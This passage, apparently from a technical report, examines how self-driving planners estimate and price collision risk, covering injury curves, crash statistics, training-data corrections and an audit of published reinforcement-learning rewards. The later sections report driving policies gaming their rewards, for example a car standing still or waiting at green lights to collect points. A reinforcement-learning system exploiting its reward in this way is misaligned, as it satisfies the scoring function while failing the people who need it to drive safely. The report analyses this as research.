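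Some of the difference between countries comes from the vehicles. Monfort and Mueller measured the height of the bonnet's front edge, which was 75 cm on the median car in their sample and 109 cm on the median pickup truck. At 24 km/h, the height made little difference to the risk of serious injury, which was 9.4% with the car and 10.8% with the pickup. At 56 km/h, the risk was 51.8% with the car and 90.5% with the pickup. Their separate curve for ordinary cars was close to the German one. A company that moves its driving software from a low car to a tall van should therefore recalculate its collision costs, even if the van drives the same way.

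For people in cars, the risk also depends on the direction of the impact. Jurewicz and colleagues found a 10% risk of serious injury at a delta-v of 30 km/h in head-on crashes, 24 km/h when the impact was on the far side of the car from the occupant, and 20 km/h when it was on the occupant's own side. In the left turn, the oncoming car would probably hit the self-driving car in the side, with a delta-v of 26 km/h. By those figures, a passenger on either side would face a risk above 10%. The cyclist's closing speed of 25 km/h is well below the 44 km/h at which Lübbe and colleagues found a 10% risk, so hitting the car could be more harmful than hitting the cyclist.

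That comparison could mislead because the two studies cover different kinds of crashes. Jurewicz and colleagues estimated the risk in crashes serious enough for a vehicle to be towed away, while the German database records crashes in which someone was injured. A planner needs the risk in any collision, including those that injure no one. If the data leave out harmless collisions, the curve will overstate the risk, especially at low speeds. In a 2024 study of car occupants, Lubbe, Jeppsson and colleagues added estimated damage-only crashes to the German data, which changed the results notably at low speeds and marginally at high ones. Monfort and Mueller's databases contained too many severe crashes, so they reweighted the cases to match national figures.

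### Why one cost ratio cannot fit every speed

A fixed collision cost is an average over crashes at many speeds. Kovaceva, Bálint and colleagues (2019), in *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems*, give a formula for the expected number of people injured in a set of crashes:

E(N) = ∫ f(v) × r(v) dv

Here f(v) is the number of crashes at speed v and r(v) is the risk of injury at that speed. Dividing the result by the total number of crashes gives the average harm per crash, which an engineer could use as a flat penalty.

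But the cost ratio between cyclists and cars changes with speed. An illustrative calculation starts from the 10% points that Lübbe and colleagues found for cyclists and car drivers. It gives both curves the steepness of Monfort and Mueller's pedestrian curve, in which each extra km/h raises the odds of serious injury by about 10%. For the driver, it uses delta-v, which is half the closing speed when two equal cars collide.

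| Closing speed | Risk to the cyclist | Risk to each car driver | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 1.2% | 0.17% | 7 |
| 50 km/h | 16% | 0.66% | 24 |
| 80 km/h | 75% | 2.5% | 30 |
| 110 km/h | 98% | 9.2% | 11 |

The ratio rises at first because the cyclist's risk climbs faster. It falls again once serious injury to the cyclist is almost certain, because only the driver's risk can still grow. The exact ratios depend on the borrowed steepness, but any pair of S-shaped curves with different midpoints would have a similar problem.

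The table compares a cyclist and a car at the same closing speed, but at a junction the two closing speeds usually differ. In the left turn, they are 25 km/h for the cyclist and 52 km/h for the car. The same curves give a risk of 1.9% for the cyclist and 0.7% for each driver, a ratio of 2.7. If each car carries one person, the total harm of hitting the cyclist is only 1.3 times that of hitting the other car. An engineer who applied the second row's ratio of 24 here would make the self-driving car far more cautious around the cyclist than the difference in expected injuries justifies.

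A planner can avoid a fixed ratio by calculating the harm separately for each possible collision, as Geisslinger's does. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) adds geometric detail by dividing each road user into sections, such as front, middle and rear, and allowing a different severity function for every pair of sections that might collide. The calculation is fast enough to run while the car drives. The paper's example measures severity by kinetic energy, which rises with the square of speed and therefore increases by a factor of 2.8 between 30 and 50 km/h. Monfort and Mueller's probability of serious injury increases by a factor of 3.3 over the same range.

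### Converting injuries into dollars

A probability of serious injury still has to be put on the same scale as delay and discomfort, and one way to do that is to give it a dollar value. The U.S. Department of Transportation's guidance uses the value of a statistical life for deaths and, for other injuries, a fraction of that value for each MAIS level, based on the loss of quality of life.

| Injury level | Fraction of the value of a statistical life | Value in 2024 dollars |
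|---|---|---|
| MAIS 1 (minor) | 0.003 | $41,000 |
| MAIS 2 (moderate) | 0.047 | $644,000 |
| MAIS 3 (serious) | 0.105 | $1.4 million |
| MAIS 4 (severe) | 0.266 | $3.6 million |
| MAIS 5 (critical) | 0.593 | $8.1 million |
| Death | 1 | $13.7 million |

Monfort and Mueller published formulas for a pedestrian's risk at three injury thresholds, which can be used to estimate the cost of a collision. At 30 km/h, an average pedestrian has a 41% risk of an injury at MAIS 2 or above, a 16% risk at MAIS 3 or above and a 0.8% risk of death. If every non-fatal injury above MAIS 2 is counted as MAIS 3, the expected cost is about $490,000, and deaths account for just over a fifth of it. At 50 km/h, the expected cost is about $2 million, and deaths account for more than half.

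The earlier left-turn example included only deaths and used a cost of $137,000 for hitting a cyclist. With a cost of $490,000, the collision probability that justifies a ten-second wait would fall from about 1 in 2.3 million to about 1 in 8 million.

Pricing several levels of injury requires several curves. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) uses NHTSA curves for people in cars, one for each severity threshold, but above a delta-v of 85 km/h, the curve for any injury is inconsistent with the curves for more severe injuries. Researchers can also predict the cost directly, without estimating the probability of each injury level. The National Academies' *Build and Analyze Harm Analysis Dataset for Frontal, Oblique, and Side Crashes* fitted linear models that estimate the cost of occupants' injuries from measures of crash severity,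 using crashes in which the car had recorded its own motion.

The official value of a statistical life reflects what people will pay to reduce their own risk, so it leaves out relatives' grief, ambulance costs and the time other people lose on a blocked road. The department applies the same national average regardless of a person's age or income.

### Value judgements in the harm model

Geisslinger and colleagues left property damage out of their model because they hold that personal injury must clearly take priority. They also declined to decide whether death is worse than an injury that limits someone for life. But a scale based on the probability of MAIS3+ gives both the same weight as a broken thigh bone. Under the Department of Transportation's fractions, one death counts as much as nine or ten MAIS 3 injuries. The choice of scale affects the estimated benefit of slowing down. In Monfort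 and Mueller's formulas, an impact at 50 km/h instead of 30 km/h makes a serious injury about three times as likely and a death about eleven times as likely. A planner that measures harm by MAIS3+ alone counts only the threefold increase.

The model also excludes age, gender and quality of life, as ethics committees recommend. Age has a large effect on injury risk. At 30 km/h, Monfort and Mueller's formula gives a risk of serious injury of about 11% for a 25-year-old pedestrian and 37% for an 80-year-old. A planner that ignores age would use about 16% for both, underestimating the older person's risk by more than half.

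Helmet use is not an input either, but it still affects any curve fitted to real crashes. If many of the cyclists in the records wore helmets, the average risk is lower than the risk to a rider without one, and the planner will apply that average to every cyclist.

Another choice is whether to count the number of people at risk. In *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, Pickering and Burnham (2022) simulated a car that must hit either a group of pedestrians or a rigid barrier, and varied the number of pedestrians and occupants. They valued everyone equally and held the pedestrians' age fixed. They judged harm to pedestrians by impact speed and harm to occupants by how far the front of the car crumples, with anything under 59 cm counting as low risk. To compare the two, they had to put speed and crumpling on a common scale of harm, so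 the result depends on how many centimetres of crumpling they treated as equivalent to a given impact speed.

A self-driving car usually doesn't know how many people are in the vehicle it might hit, or where they are sitting. Geisslinger's regressions initially rated a crash on the driver's side as worse than the same crash on the passenger's side, because there is always someone in the driver's seat and often nobody beside them. A planner using those results would have favored hitting other cars on the passenger's side. Geisslinger made the two sides equal in the model. This makes the estimate less accurate for a car with only a driver in it, but removes the bias against front-seat passengers.

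## What can crash statistics say about the chance of a collision?

Official crash statistics cover whole countries and separate cyclists from car occupants, but they count people hurt over a year in crashes of every kind. A car at a junction needs the probability of one kind of crash in the next few seconds.

### Deaths per year, per mile and per trip

In Great Britain, 79 cyclists and 629 car occupants died on the roads in 2025, according to official figures compiled by Brake, a road safety charity. NHTSA's *Bicyclists and Other Cyclists* (2026) lists 1,103 cyclists among 39,254 road deaths in the United States in 2024, or 2.8%. Cyclists make up 10% of road deaths in the European Union, according to ETSC, a road safety organisation in Brussels. If an engineer treated these counts as collision probabilities, the resulting car would turn in front of cyclists more readily than in front of other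 cars.

Dividing by distance reverses the comparison. Cars covered 262.4 billion miles in Britain in 2025, according to the Department for Transport's *Road traffic estimates in Great Britain*, so 2.4 car occupants died per billion miles. Cyclists died at about nine times that rate, 22 per billion miles, and were seriously injured at 29 times the rate for car occupants.

Other denominators give other ratios:

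| Measure | Place and period | Cyclists | Car occupants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 100,000 inhabitants | US, 2016 | 0.26 | 7.6 | 0.03 |
| Deaths per billion vehicle miles | Britain, 2025 | 22 | 2.4 | 9 |
| Deaths per 100 million trips | US, 1999–2003 | 20.9 | 9.2 | 2.3 |

The figures per inhabitant come from the League of American Bicyclists' *The Case for Making the Best of Limited Safety Data*. Those per trip come from *Motor vehicle crash injury rates by mode of travel, United States* (Beck, Dellinger and O'Neil, 2007). A French study by Bouaoun and colleagues, cited in *The role of safety in modal choice and shift*, put the ratio at about 1.5, both per trip and per hour. *Exposure-Based, ‘Like-for-Like’ Assessment of Road Safety by Travel Mode* (Mindell, Leslie and Wardlaw, 2012) found that deaths per hour in England differed by at most a factor of about three among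 walking, cycling and driving. Bicycle trips are usually shorter and slower than car trips, so the gap narrows when researchers divide by trips or hours instead of miles. Some of the variation also comes from differences in place and year.

A count can rise while the risk falls. British cyclist deaths rose from 100 in 2019 to 141 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. But the distance cycled rose from 3.6 billion miles to 5.3 billion, according to the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* (2025), so deaths per billion miles fell from 28 to 27.

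Death rates also combine the chance of a crash with the chance of dying in it. Bowman, Flannagan and colleagues (2024) report in *GDPR-anonymous population overlap estimation* that pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists made up 1.2% of the people in Michigan's crashes but 25.1% of the deaths and suspected serious injuries. A planner that used a death rate as its collision probability and then multiplied it by harm would count severity twice.

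Many of the crashes also have little to do with a turning car. Of the 79 cyclists who died in Britain in 2025, 45 were in crashes involving a car and 12 in crashes with no other vehicle, according to road.cc, a cycling news site. Between 2020 and 2024, 62% of cyclist deaths happened away from junctions.

### The risk of one turn

In the imaginary city described earlier, cyclists accounted for only 50 of 500 crashes, but there was one crash per 4,000 encounters with them, five times the rate for cars. Those encounters include the ones in which the driver waited. Suppose drivers waited in 150,000 of the 200,000 encounters with cyclists and turned in the other 50,000. All 50 crashes happened during turns, so the risk of turning was 1 in 1,000. It also depended heavily on how soon the cyclist would arrive:

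| Time until the cyclist arrives | Turns | Crashes | Risk per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 6 seconds | 45,000 | 5 | 1 in 9,000 |
| 5 to 6 seconds | 4,000 | 5 | 1 in 800 |
| Less than 5 seconds | 1,000 | 40 | 1 in 25 |

The cyclist in the example is 5.4 seconds away, so the middle row applies. It contains only five crashes, and the next year's count could be two or nine by chance alone. Separating day from night or wet roads from dry ones would leave even fewer crashes in each row. With the invented costs used earlier, the car yields to a cyclist whenever the risk exceeds 1 in 20,000. If it relied on this table, it would never turn in front of an approaching cyclist, however far away.

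### Crashes missing from police records

British cyclists don't have to tell the police about a collision, and the Department for Transport warns that their non-fatal injuries are among the most likely to go unreported. *Injury and fatality risks for child pedestrians and cyclists on public roads*, a study of American children, compared police records with hospital records and put under-reporting in the police data at about 37% for non-fatal cyclist injuries and 16% for pedestrian injuries. In some European countries, fewer than 10% of injured cyclists appear in police statistics, according to ETSC.

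If the imaginary city's police missed 37% of crashes with cyclists and none with cars, the true number of cyclist crashes would be 79 instead of 50. The risk per encounter would be about 1 in 2,500, eight times the risk with a car. A policy trained on the police figures would turn in front of cyclists too readily.

Hospital records can overstate the number of collisions with cars, because they include people who fell off a bicycle with no car nearby. In the American hospital data, about 71% of cyclist crashes happened off the road. Death counts also depend on which crashes are included. The National Safety Council's *Bicycle Deaths* lists 1,392 American cyclist deaths in 2024, while NHTSA's count of 1,103 includes only crashes with motor vehicles.

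Minor crashes are the most likely to be missing from crash statistics. *Completeness of police reporting of traffic crashes in Nepal* compared police files with logs kept by local shopkeepers. The police had recorded only 19.6% of the crashes, but all of the deaths.

As with the injury curves, this makes the average crash look more severe than it is. Between 2020 and 2024, British police recorded 59,749 cyclists as casualties of a collision with a single car, and 231 of them, or 0.39%, died. If the police missed 37% of the casualties but none of the deaths, the true figure would be 0.24%. An engineer who took both the crash rate and the harm per crash from police records would still get the right number of deaths, because the two errors cancel. But if the collision probability comes from the car's prediction software and only the harm comes from the records, the expected cost is too high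 and the car waits too often.

### How much people cycle

Cycling also lacks good exposure data. The League of American Bicyclists points out that the United States regularly counts vehicle miles but not miles cycled. A national travel survey estimates the distance cycled about once a decade. Between surveys, analysts often use the number of people who cycle to work, although commuting made up only 13% of bicycle trips in 2009 and 20% in 2017.

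If the total amount of cycling and the number of crashes had both stayed the same between those years, crashes per commuter would have fallen by 35%. A policy trained on the later figure would accept more risk in front of cyclists, even though the actual risk had not changed. Underestimating how much people cycle makes each mile or encounter look too dangerous, so the car yields too often.

Even an accurate rate may not apply in another city. Across the 50 largest American cities, the League found lower cyclist death rates where more people cycled to work (correlation −0.51). Drivers may be more alert where they expect cyclists, and those cities may also have better bicycle lanes. If the death rates are per bicycle commuter, some of the correlation is automatic, because a higher count of bicycle commuters raises the cycling rate and lowers the death rate. A car that used the rate from a city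 with few cyclists could be too cautious in a city with many.

### A planner that consults a crash database

A crash file contains no encounters that ended safely, so it can show what share of crashes happened in the dark but not how much darkness increases the chance of a crash. According to NHTSA, 52% of American cyclist deaths in 2024 happened in the dark. To work out the effect of darkness on risk, we would also need to know how much cycling took place in the dark, which the file doesn't record. The risk of death per mile would be about six times as high in the dark as in other light if 15% of miles were cycled in the dark, but the same if 52% were.

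*Planning Automated Driving with Accident Experience Referencing and Common-sense Inferencing* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that uses crash records to check a planner's decisions. Before the car carries out a manoeuvre, the system assesses whether the resulting situation would be safe and approves or blocks the manoeuvre. Its crash component looks for similar past crashes, predicts whether a crash in this situation would be severe, and rates its severity on a five-level scale. The scale gives 10 points for each death, 6 for each person in the more serious injury categories, and fewer for events such as fires and overturned vehicles.

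The team used 1,614,748 records from NHTSA's databases of fatal and police-reported crashes, covering 1975 to 2018. It trained the models on 80% of the records and tested them on the rest. The models correctly classified 92% of the test crashes as severe or not severe, but assigned only 51% to the right severity level. They identified 29% of the crashes at the highest level.

The 92% score is only 12 percentage points higher than a program would get by always answering "severe", because 80% of the test crashes were severe. Severe crashes are common in the data because NHTSA collects every fatal crash but only a sample of the others. The inputs also include details that police record after a crash, such as the event that made it unavoidable and what the driver did to avoid it. A car does not have that information while it is still deciding whether to turn.

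The results also don't show how likely a crash is, because every record the models learned from was a crash. A busy junction that millions of drivers cross safely will match many past crashes simply because so many people use it. If the car treated each match as a sign of danger, it would yield or take another route far too often. To estimate a probability, the system would need records of ordinary driving in the same conditions.

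Qiu and colleagues did not test the system in a car or in simulated driving. The perception software that would supply its 81 inputs did not yet exist. A separate component used a language model to predict how a scene might develop, for example that a ball rolling into a junction could lead to a car hitting a person. It took five to six seconds to produce an answer, which is longer than the four seconds the left turn takes.

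### Mistakes that machines do and don't make

The drivers in these records were human. In 14% of US crashes that killed a cyclist in 2024, a driver had a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08 g/dL, the legal limit in almost every state. British police recorded poor observation as a factor for 64% of the other vehicles in fatal or serious collisions with cyclists, although the Department for Transport warns that officers make these judgements quickly and often without a full investigation.

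Human crash rates include risks that a self-driving car may not have, such as drunk driving and failing to look in the right direction, since its sensors can cover every direction at once. Using those rates would therefore make the car too cautious, though it is hard to judge by how much. Removing every crash with a drunk driver would reduce fatal cyclist crashes by only 14%, and a car with good sensors can still misinterpret what they detect.

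Records of human crashes also leave out mistakes that only machines make, such as when the car in Tempe repeatedly relabelled the woman with the bicycle. A policy trained on these records would not learn to be more cautious where its own perception is weak, so it could take too much risk there. Crash rates for driverless cars include such mistakes, but there have been too few severe crashes so far to calculate separate rates for many situations.

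Data on the cyclists' own behaviour is still useful, whoever is driving. British police recorded poor observation for 51% of the cyclists in those collisions, and 13% had ridden into the road from the pavement. A car's prediction software needs to allow for both behaviours.

### Calculating the probability for one encounter

A planner can instead calculate the probability from the cyclist's predicted trajectory, and the result depends heavily on how uncertain that prediction is.

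In the left turn, the car clears the crossing point after 4 seconds and the cyclist should arrive after 5.4, a margin of 1.4 seconds. Suppose the error in the predicted arrival time follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation σ. If any arrival within 4 seconds counts as a collision, then:

collision probability = Φ((4 − 5.4) / σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. With the same invented thresholds as before, 0.005% for a cyclist and 0.05% for a car, the decision depends on σ:

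| σ | Collision probability | If a cyclist is approaching | If a car is approaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 s | 0.003% | Proceeds | Proceeds |
| 0.40 s | 0.023% | Yields | Proceeds |
| 0.50 s | 0.26% | Yields | Yields |

Increasing the standard deviation (σ) from 0.4 to 0.5 seconds makes the collision probability eleven times as high. A normal distribution may describe ordinary riding well but underestimate the chance of rare behaviour such as a sudden sprint, and this error matters most when the threshold is as low as 1 in 20,000.

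Planners can also simulate many possible futures and count the collisions. If the true probability is 0.005%, a thousand simulated futures would usually contain no collisions, so the planner would need many thousands or a method that concentrates on the dangerous ones.

Engineers can check these predictions against crash counts. If the software predicted an average collision probability of 0.02% over a million completed turns, about 200 collisions should have occurred. If there were only 20, the predictions were ten times too high on average. No company could responsibly wait for hundreds of collisions to check its predictions, so engineers also need evidence from near misses.

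### Near misses and simulated crashes

Near misses are much more common than crashes. According to *A Novel Acceleration Signal Processing Procedure for Cycling Safety Assessment*, researchers who study everyday cycling have identified near misses from video, sensor data and cyclists' own reports. In some studies, cyclists pressed a button on the bicycle or in a phone app when something dangerous happened.

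Researchers can estimate a crash rate by extrapolating from near misses. Suppose cameras at a junction record 1,000 turns in which a cyclist reaches the crossing point less than two seconds after a car has left it, and 100 in which the gap is less than one second. If the number falls tenfold again as the gap shrinks to zero, there should be about 10 collisions.

Near misses can be used to estimate the chance of a crash only if crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. A driver who sees a cyclist but leaves too little room differs from one who never looks, and counting small gaps may not help much in estimating how often the second kind of driver crashes. Counting close but controlled passes as near misses makes the estimated risk too high and the car too cautious. Relying on cyclists to press a button to record near misses leaves out dangers they didn't notice, which makes the estimate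 too low and the car not cautious enough.

Engineers can also reconstruct a real crash from police measurements, video or vehicle data, replace one of the drivers with their software, and rerun the scene in simulation to see whether the software would have avoided the crash. By varying the cyclist's speed or the moment she becomes visible, they can estimate how often the software would crash in similar scenes. They still need exposure data to know how common those scenes are, and they have to decide how the cyclist would respond to a car that behaves differently from the original.

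In *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* (2021), Moss, Gupta and colleagues searched for failures because random variations would produce few of them. Their scenes, based on NHTSA's catalogue of situations that often lead to crashes, included blind left turns and pedestrians in crosswalks. A reinforcement learning program introduced sensor errors and learned to find the most likely sequence of errors that ended in a collision. The researchers measured the severity of each failure by the closing speed at impact.

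Searching for crashes in simulation can uncover weaknesses that years of ordinary simulation might miss. But the share of runs that end in a crash depends on how good the search is at causing crashes, so it is not the probability of a collision on the road. Estimating that probability would require weighting each failure by how often the same errors occur in real driving.

### Training on too many dangerous scenes

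Dangerous scenes are also rare in training data from ordinary driving, so engineers show them to a network more often than they occur. Some training programs repeat the experiences from which the network can learn the most.

Suppose 100 out of a million recorded turns ended in a collision. An engineer builds a training set from all 100 and 900 of the safe turns. Collisions now make up 1 in 10 examples instead of 1 in 10,000, so a network trained on this set will greatly overestimate the chance of a collision. If the planner used these estimates without correction, the car would yield at almost every junction.

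When the network produces a probability, the engineer can correct it afterwards with the kind of formula that Elkan derived for a change in how common each class is. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability of a collision divided by the probability of no collision:

true odds = predicted odds × (odds in real driving / odds in the training data)

In this example the correction factor is about 0.0009:

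| Network's output | Corrected probability | If a cyclist is approaching | If a car is approaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0047% | Proceeds | Proceeds |
| 20% | 0.023% | Yields | Proceeds |
| 50% | 0.09% | Yields | Yields |

Without the correction, the car would yield in all six cases.

A policy trained by reinforcement learning may not output a collision probability that an engineer can correct. The engineer can instead weight the turns during training. Each safe turn in the sample represents about 1,111 recorded turns, while each collision represents only itself, so each safe turn should count about 1,111 times as much as a collision. The network still trains on every collision, but it no longer learns that one turn in ten ends in a collision.

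Oversampling causes this bias when scenes are chosen because they ended badly, or because of something the policy cannot observe, such as a cyclist being about to swerve. A policy trained mostly with swerving cyclists will expect cyclists to swerve, and may wait for riders who would have carried straight on. If an engineer instead adds more left turns in front of cyclists because those turns are difficult, and keeps safe and unsafe outcomes in their natural proportions, the risk of each such turn stays the same in the data.

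## How have researchers priced collisions so far?

Correcting the training data makes simulated crashes occur at a realistic rate. How strongly the policy then avoids them depends on the collision cost. In most of the reward functions that researchers have checked, this cost was so low that a car would receive more reward by setting off and crashing on the way than by staying parked.

### An audit of published rewards

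Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully described its training problem, so they wrote to the other papers' authors for the missing details. They could use nine of the ten reward functions to compare a car that reaches its destination, one that crashes halfway there, and one that never leaves its parking space.

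Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher return to a guaranteed crash than to a parked car, though almost anyone would choose the parked car. The audit does not apply road safety standards to one of the seven, which came from a racing game. The table shows two of the functions that failed this test and the two that passed.

| Reward function | Penalty for the crash | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the drive |
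|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's original paper (2017) | 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL (2018) | 100 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Isele and colleagues (2018) | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive (2019) | about 2,300 | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

(The audit prints −516 for the LeTS-Drive crash, which omits the effect of speed. The table uses the value that matches its final result.)

The reward in CARLA's original paper gives 1 point per metre, so a few millimetres of progress outweigh the collision penalty. CIRL subtracts 100 points for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian, but it gives 60 points for every tenth of a second at 60 km/h, so the car makes up for the penalty in less than two tenths of a second. In both cases the car loses much more than the penalty when it crashes, because the run ends and it can't earn points for the rest of the trip.

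These totals depend on assumptions about speed and distance. Where a paper gave too little information, Knox and colleagues assumed a trip of 1 km. When the crash penalty is fixed and every metre earns a reward, crashing halfway through a longer trip scores even higher.

The audit found another fault in 13 of the 19 papers, which rewarded habits that usually accompany good driving instead of rewarding good outcomes. One subtracted points for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

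### Indifference points

The two reward functions that passed the first test can still tolerate far too many crashes. Knox and colleagues measured this with the indifference point, the crash rate at which a cost function rates driving and staying parked as equally good. If p is the share of drives that succeed and G is the return, then at the indifference point:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

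In their example, a crash is worth −10, staying parked −5 and a successful drive 10. The solution is p = 0.25, or one success for every three crashes. To convert this to a distance, they count the successful drives per crash, add half a drive for the one that ended in the crash, and multiply by the length of the route:

distance per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

With a 1 km route, this reward function would favour driving over parking for any car that travels more than 0.83 km between crashes.

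The same calculation gives 0.11 km for the reward function by Isele and colleagues and 1.02 km for LeTS-Drive. The audit also estimated the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old Americans by multiplying the age group's usual rate by 37. Under LeTS-Drive, the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers and still be acceptable. The human figures include only crashes reported to the police, while a simulator can count every bump, but unreported bumps are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

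Together, the two figures imply that a drunk teenager drives roughly 2,000 km between crashes. Isele and colleagues trained their car to cross a junction, a distance of about 20 metres, so 2,000 km is about 100,000 crossings. A successful crossing earns 1.8 points more than staying put. To hold the car to even the drunk teenager's level of safety, they would have had to set the crash penalty at about 180,000 points instead of 10.

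*Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019) used similarly small numbers. Its reward function gave 1 for reaching the goal and subtracted between 1 and 5 for a collision. If actions themselves carry no penalty, a collision penalty of 1 makes driving worthwhile as long as fewer than half of all drives end in a crash. With a penalty of 5, the limit is one in six.

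### Tuning by trial and error

Eight of the author teams told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen their rewards. All eight had trained a policy, looked at how it drove, adjusted the reward and repeated the process until they were satisfied. A collision penalty chosen this way is one that worked with a particular algorithm, simulator and length of training. It need not reflect how bad a collision is, and it may stop working if any of those changes.

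Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained Roach, a driving program whose reward resembles one of the eight, using a standard algorithm that updates the policy after each batch of simulated experience. Roach's score on a CARLA benchmark fell from 34 out of 100 to 2 when the batch size rose from 256 samples to 1,024. With the larger batches, the car stood still on many routes, where it could collect points for being in the right position and facing the right way. With CaRL's simpler reward, the same change raised the score from 21 to 38.

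Knox and colleagues accept revising a reward when a policy's behaviour changes researchers' view of good driving, but they object to redefining good driving so that a particular algorithm can achieve it. One alternative they propose is to express every outcome in money, which would give the reward's weights a basis outside the simulator.

### The car that never moves

The main defence of small penalties is that large ones can prevent a car from learning at all. An untrained policy crashes constantly. If each crash carries a large penalty, the policy soon learns that standing still scores best, and then it never gets the practice it needs.

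Under the reward function by Isele and colleagues, a large crash penalty can make staying put better than trying to cross the junction. If an untrained car crashes in half its attempts, a penalty of 180,000 gives crossing an expected return of about −90,000, compared with −1 for staying put. Even with their actual penalty of 10, crossing has an expected return of −4.65, so staying put is still better. With a penalty of 2, the expected return rises to −0.65, which makes crossing the better choice.

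Knox and colleagues answer that the penalty can start small and rise during training. In this example, it could start at 2, rise to about 180 by the time the car crashes in one of every 100 attempts, and reach 180,000 when the rate falls to one in 100,000. The final reward function then describes the safety people want, and the temporary values only help the car learn. Starting with a policy that already drives fairly well would also help. The audit did not test either method.

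Parts of the reward other than a large collision penalty can also teach a car to stand still, as they did with Roach. Roach also sometimes learned to wait at green lights, because it earned points for every moment it spent stationary at a red one. Jaeger and colleagues found a similar weakness in a version of their own reward that gave separate points for comfort, keeping to the speed limit and avoiding imminent collisions. A parked car gets the maximum score on all three. That version worked in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic, where each scene begins with the car already moving at a human driver's speed, but it made the driving worse in preliminary CARLA experiments.

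### Why rare crashes are hard to learn from

Training also becomes harder as a policy that has learned to move improves, because crashes become rare and the penalty for them must be huge to matter. This combination makes the learning signal extremely noisy. In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) calculated how noisy the signal becomes.

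Suppose a drive ends in a crash with probability p, a drive that crashes has a return of −r, and every other drive has a return between −1 and 1. Crashes then reduce the average return by p × r. If p × r is small, a reckless policy can gain more from quicker manoeuvres than it loses in crashes. To prevent this, r must be much larger than 1/p.

The variance measures how widely the returns are spread around their average. For a return R, with E standing for the average:

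Var(R) = E(R²) − (E(R))²

Crashes alone contribute p × r² to the first term, and the other drives cannot reduce it because squares are never negative. The average return cannot be further from zero than p × r + (1 − p). Therefore:

Var(R) ≥ p × r² − (p × r + 1 − p)²

When p is tiny and r is at least 1/p, the first term is far larger than the second, so the variance is approximately p × r².

In the earlier example of a left turn in front of a cyclist, hitting the cyclist has an invented cost of 20,000, and the yield threshold is a collision probability of 1 in 20,000. At that probability, turning has an expected collision cost of 1, but the variance is about 20,000, so estimating the average cost with a standard error of 0.1 would take two million simulated turns.

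If the policy learns from batches of 1,000 turns, about 95% of the batches contain no collision. In those batches, turning appears to save time at no risk. In most of the others, a single collision raises the average cost by 20, which is twenty times the cost of waiting. Most updates therefore shift the policy slightly towards turning, while an occasional update shifts it sharply away. These shifts balance out only over a very large number of batches.

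Realistic values make this much worse. With the federal values for time and injuries, the threshold collision risk for a ten-second wait was about 1 in 8 million, so a simulator would need to run an average of eight million turns at that risk to produce one collision.

Reinforcement learning programs often reduce noise by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the usual return, from each result. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this is not enough here, because the baseline estimate is just as noisy. They therefore take safety out of the learned reward. A network learns which vehicles to give way to, and a separate, non-learning planner rejects any trajectory that comes too close to another road user. The planner still depends on accurate predictions of where other road users will go.

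Another option is to make danger common in the simulator. CaRL trained for 300 million steps at ten steps per second. At 16.4 km/h, the average speed it eventually reached, that is about 137,000 km, roughly half the distance a typical American drives between crashes. Because the training program tried to place a hazard, such as a car running a red light, about every 100 metres, the policy still had many crashes to learn from, but it learned in traffic far more dangerous than a real city's.

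A reward function can also penalize risk before a collision happens. If the software estimates a 1-in-20,000 chance of hitting the cyclist, it can subtract 1 point on every such turn instead of 20,000 points on the one turn in 20,000 that ends in a collision. The average penalty is the same and nearly all the noise disappears, but any error in the estimated probability carries over to the penalty. Li and Okhrin's agent takes a similar approach, combining collision probability with harm. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a penalty for actual collisions with a continuous penalty for risky situations, such as a short time to collision.

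### Different penalties for different road users

Most collision penalties so far are the same whatever the car hits. In their review, Abouelazm and colleagues cite a dozen papers with a single collision penalty and only two that vary it by type of road user. Two others base the penalty on the amount of damage, which is available in a simulator but which a real car can hardly measure.

A single collision penalty can be very low even in a program designed for pedestrians. Deshpande, Vaufreydaz and Spalanzani (2020), in *Behavioral decision-making for urban autonomous driving in the presence of pedestrians*, trained a car to drive through crowded junctions. The car loses 10 points for hitting a pedestrian and 1 point for each step it stands still. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, as it does in the simulator, the penalties for stopping for one second add up to the penalty for hitting someone.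 But training gives each step 10% less weight than the one before, so even an endless stop never loses the car more than 10 points. The car also loses up to 3 points per step for near misses, which gives it some reason to slow down earlier.

LeTS-Drive scales the penalty with speed. Cai and Hsu (2021), in *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving*, use this formula for a collision with any road user or obstacle:

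penalty = 1,000 × (v² + 0.5)

At 1 m/s the penalty is 1,500, and at the car's top speed of 6 m/s it is 36,500. Braking therefore lowers the penalty even when the car can no longer avoid the crash. In the 2019 version, v is the self-driving car's own speed. A car turning at 15 km/h would receive a penalty of about 17,900 whether it hit a cyclist or a car coming the other way at 50 km/h. The formula leaves out the other road user's speed, mass and protection, all of which affect the harm.

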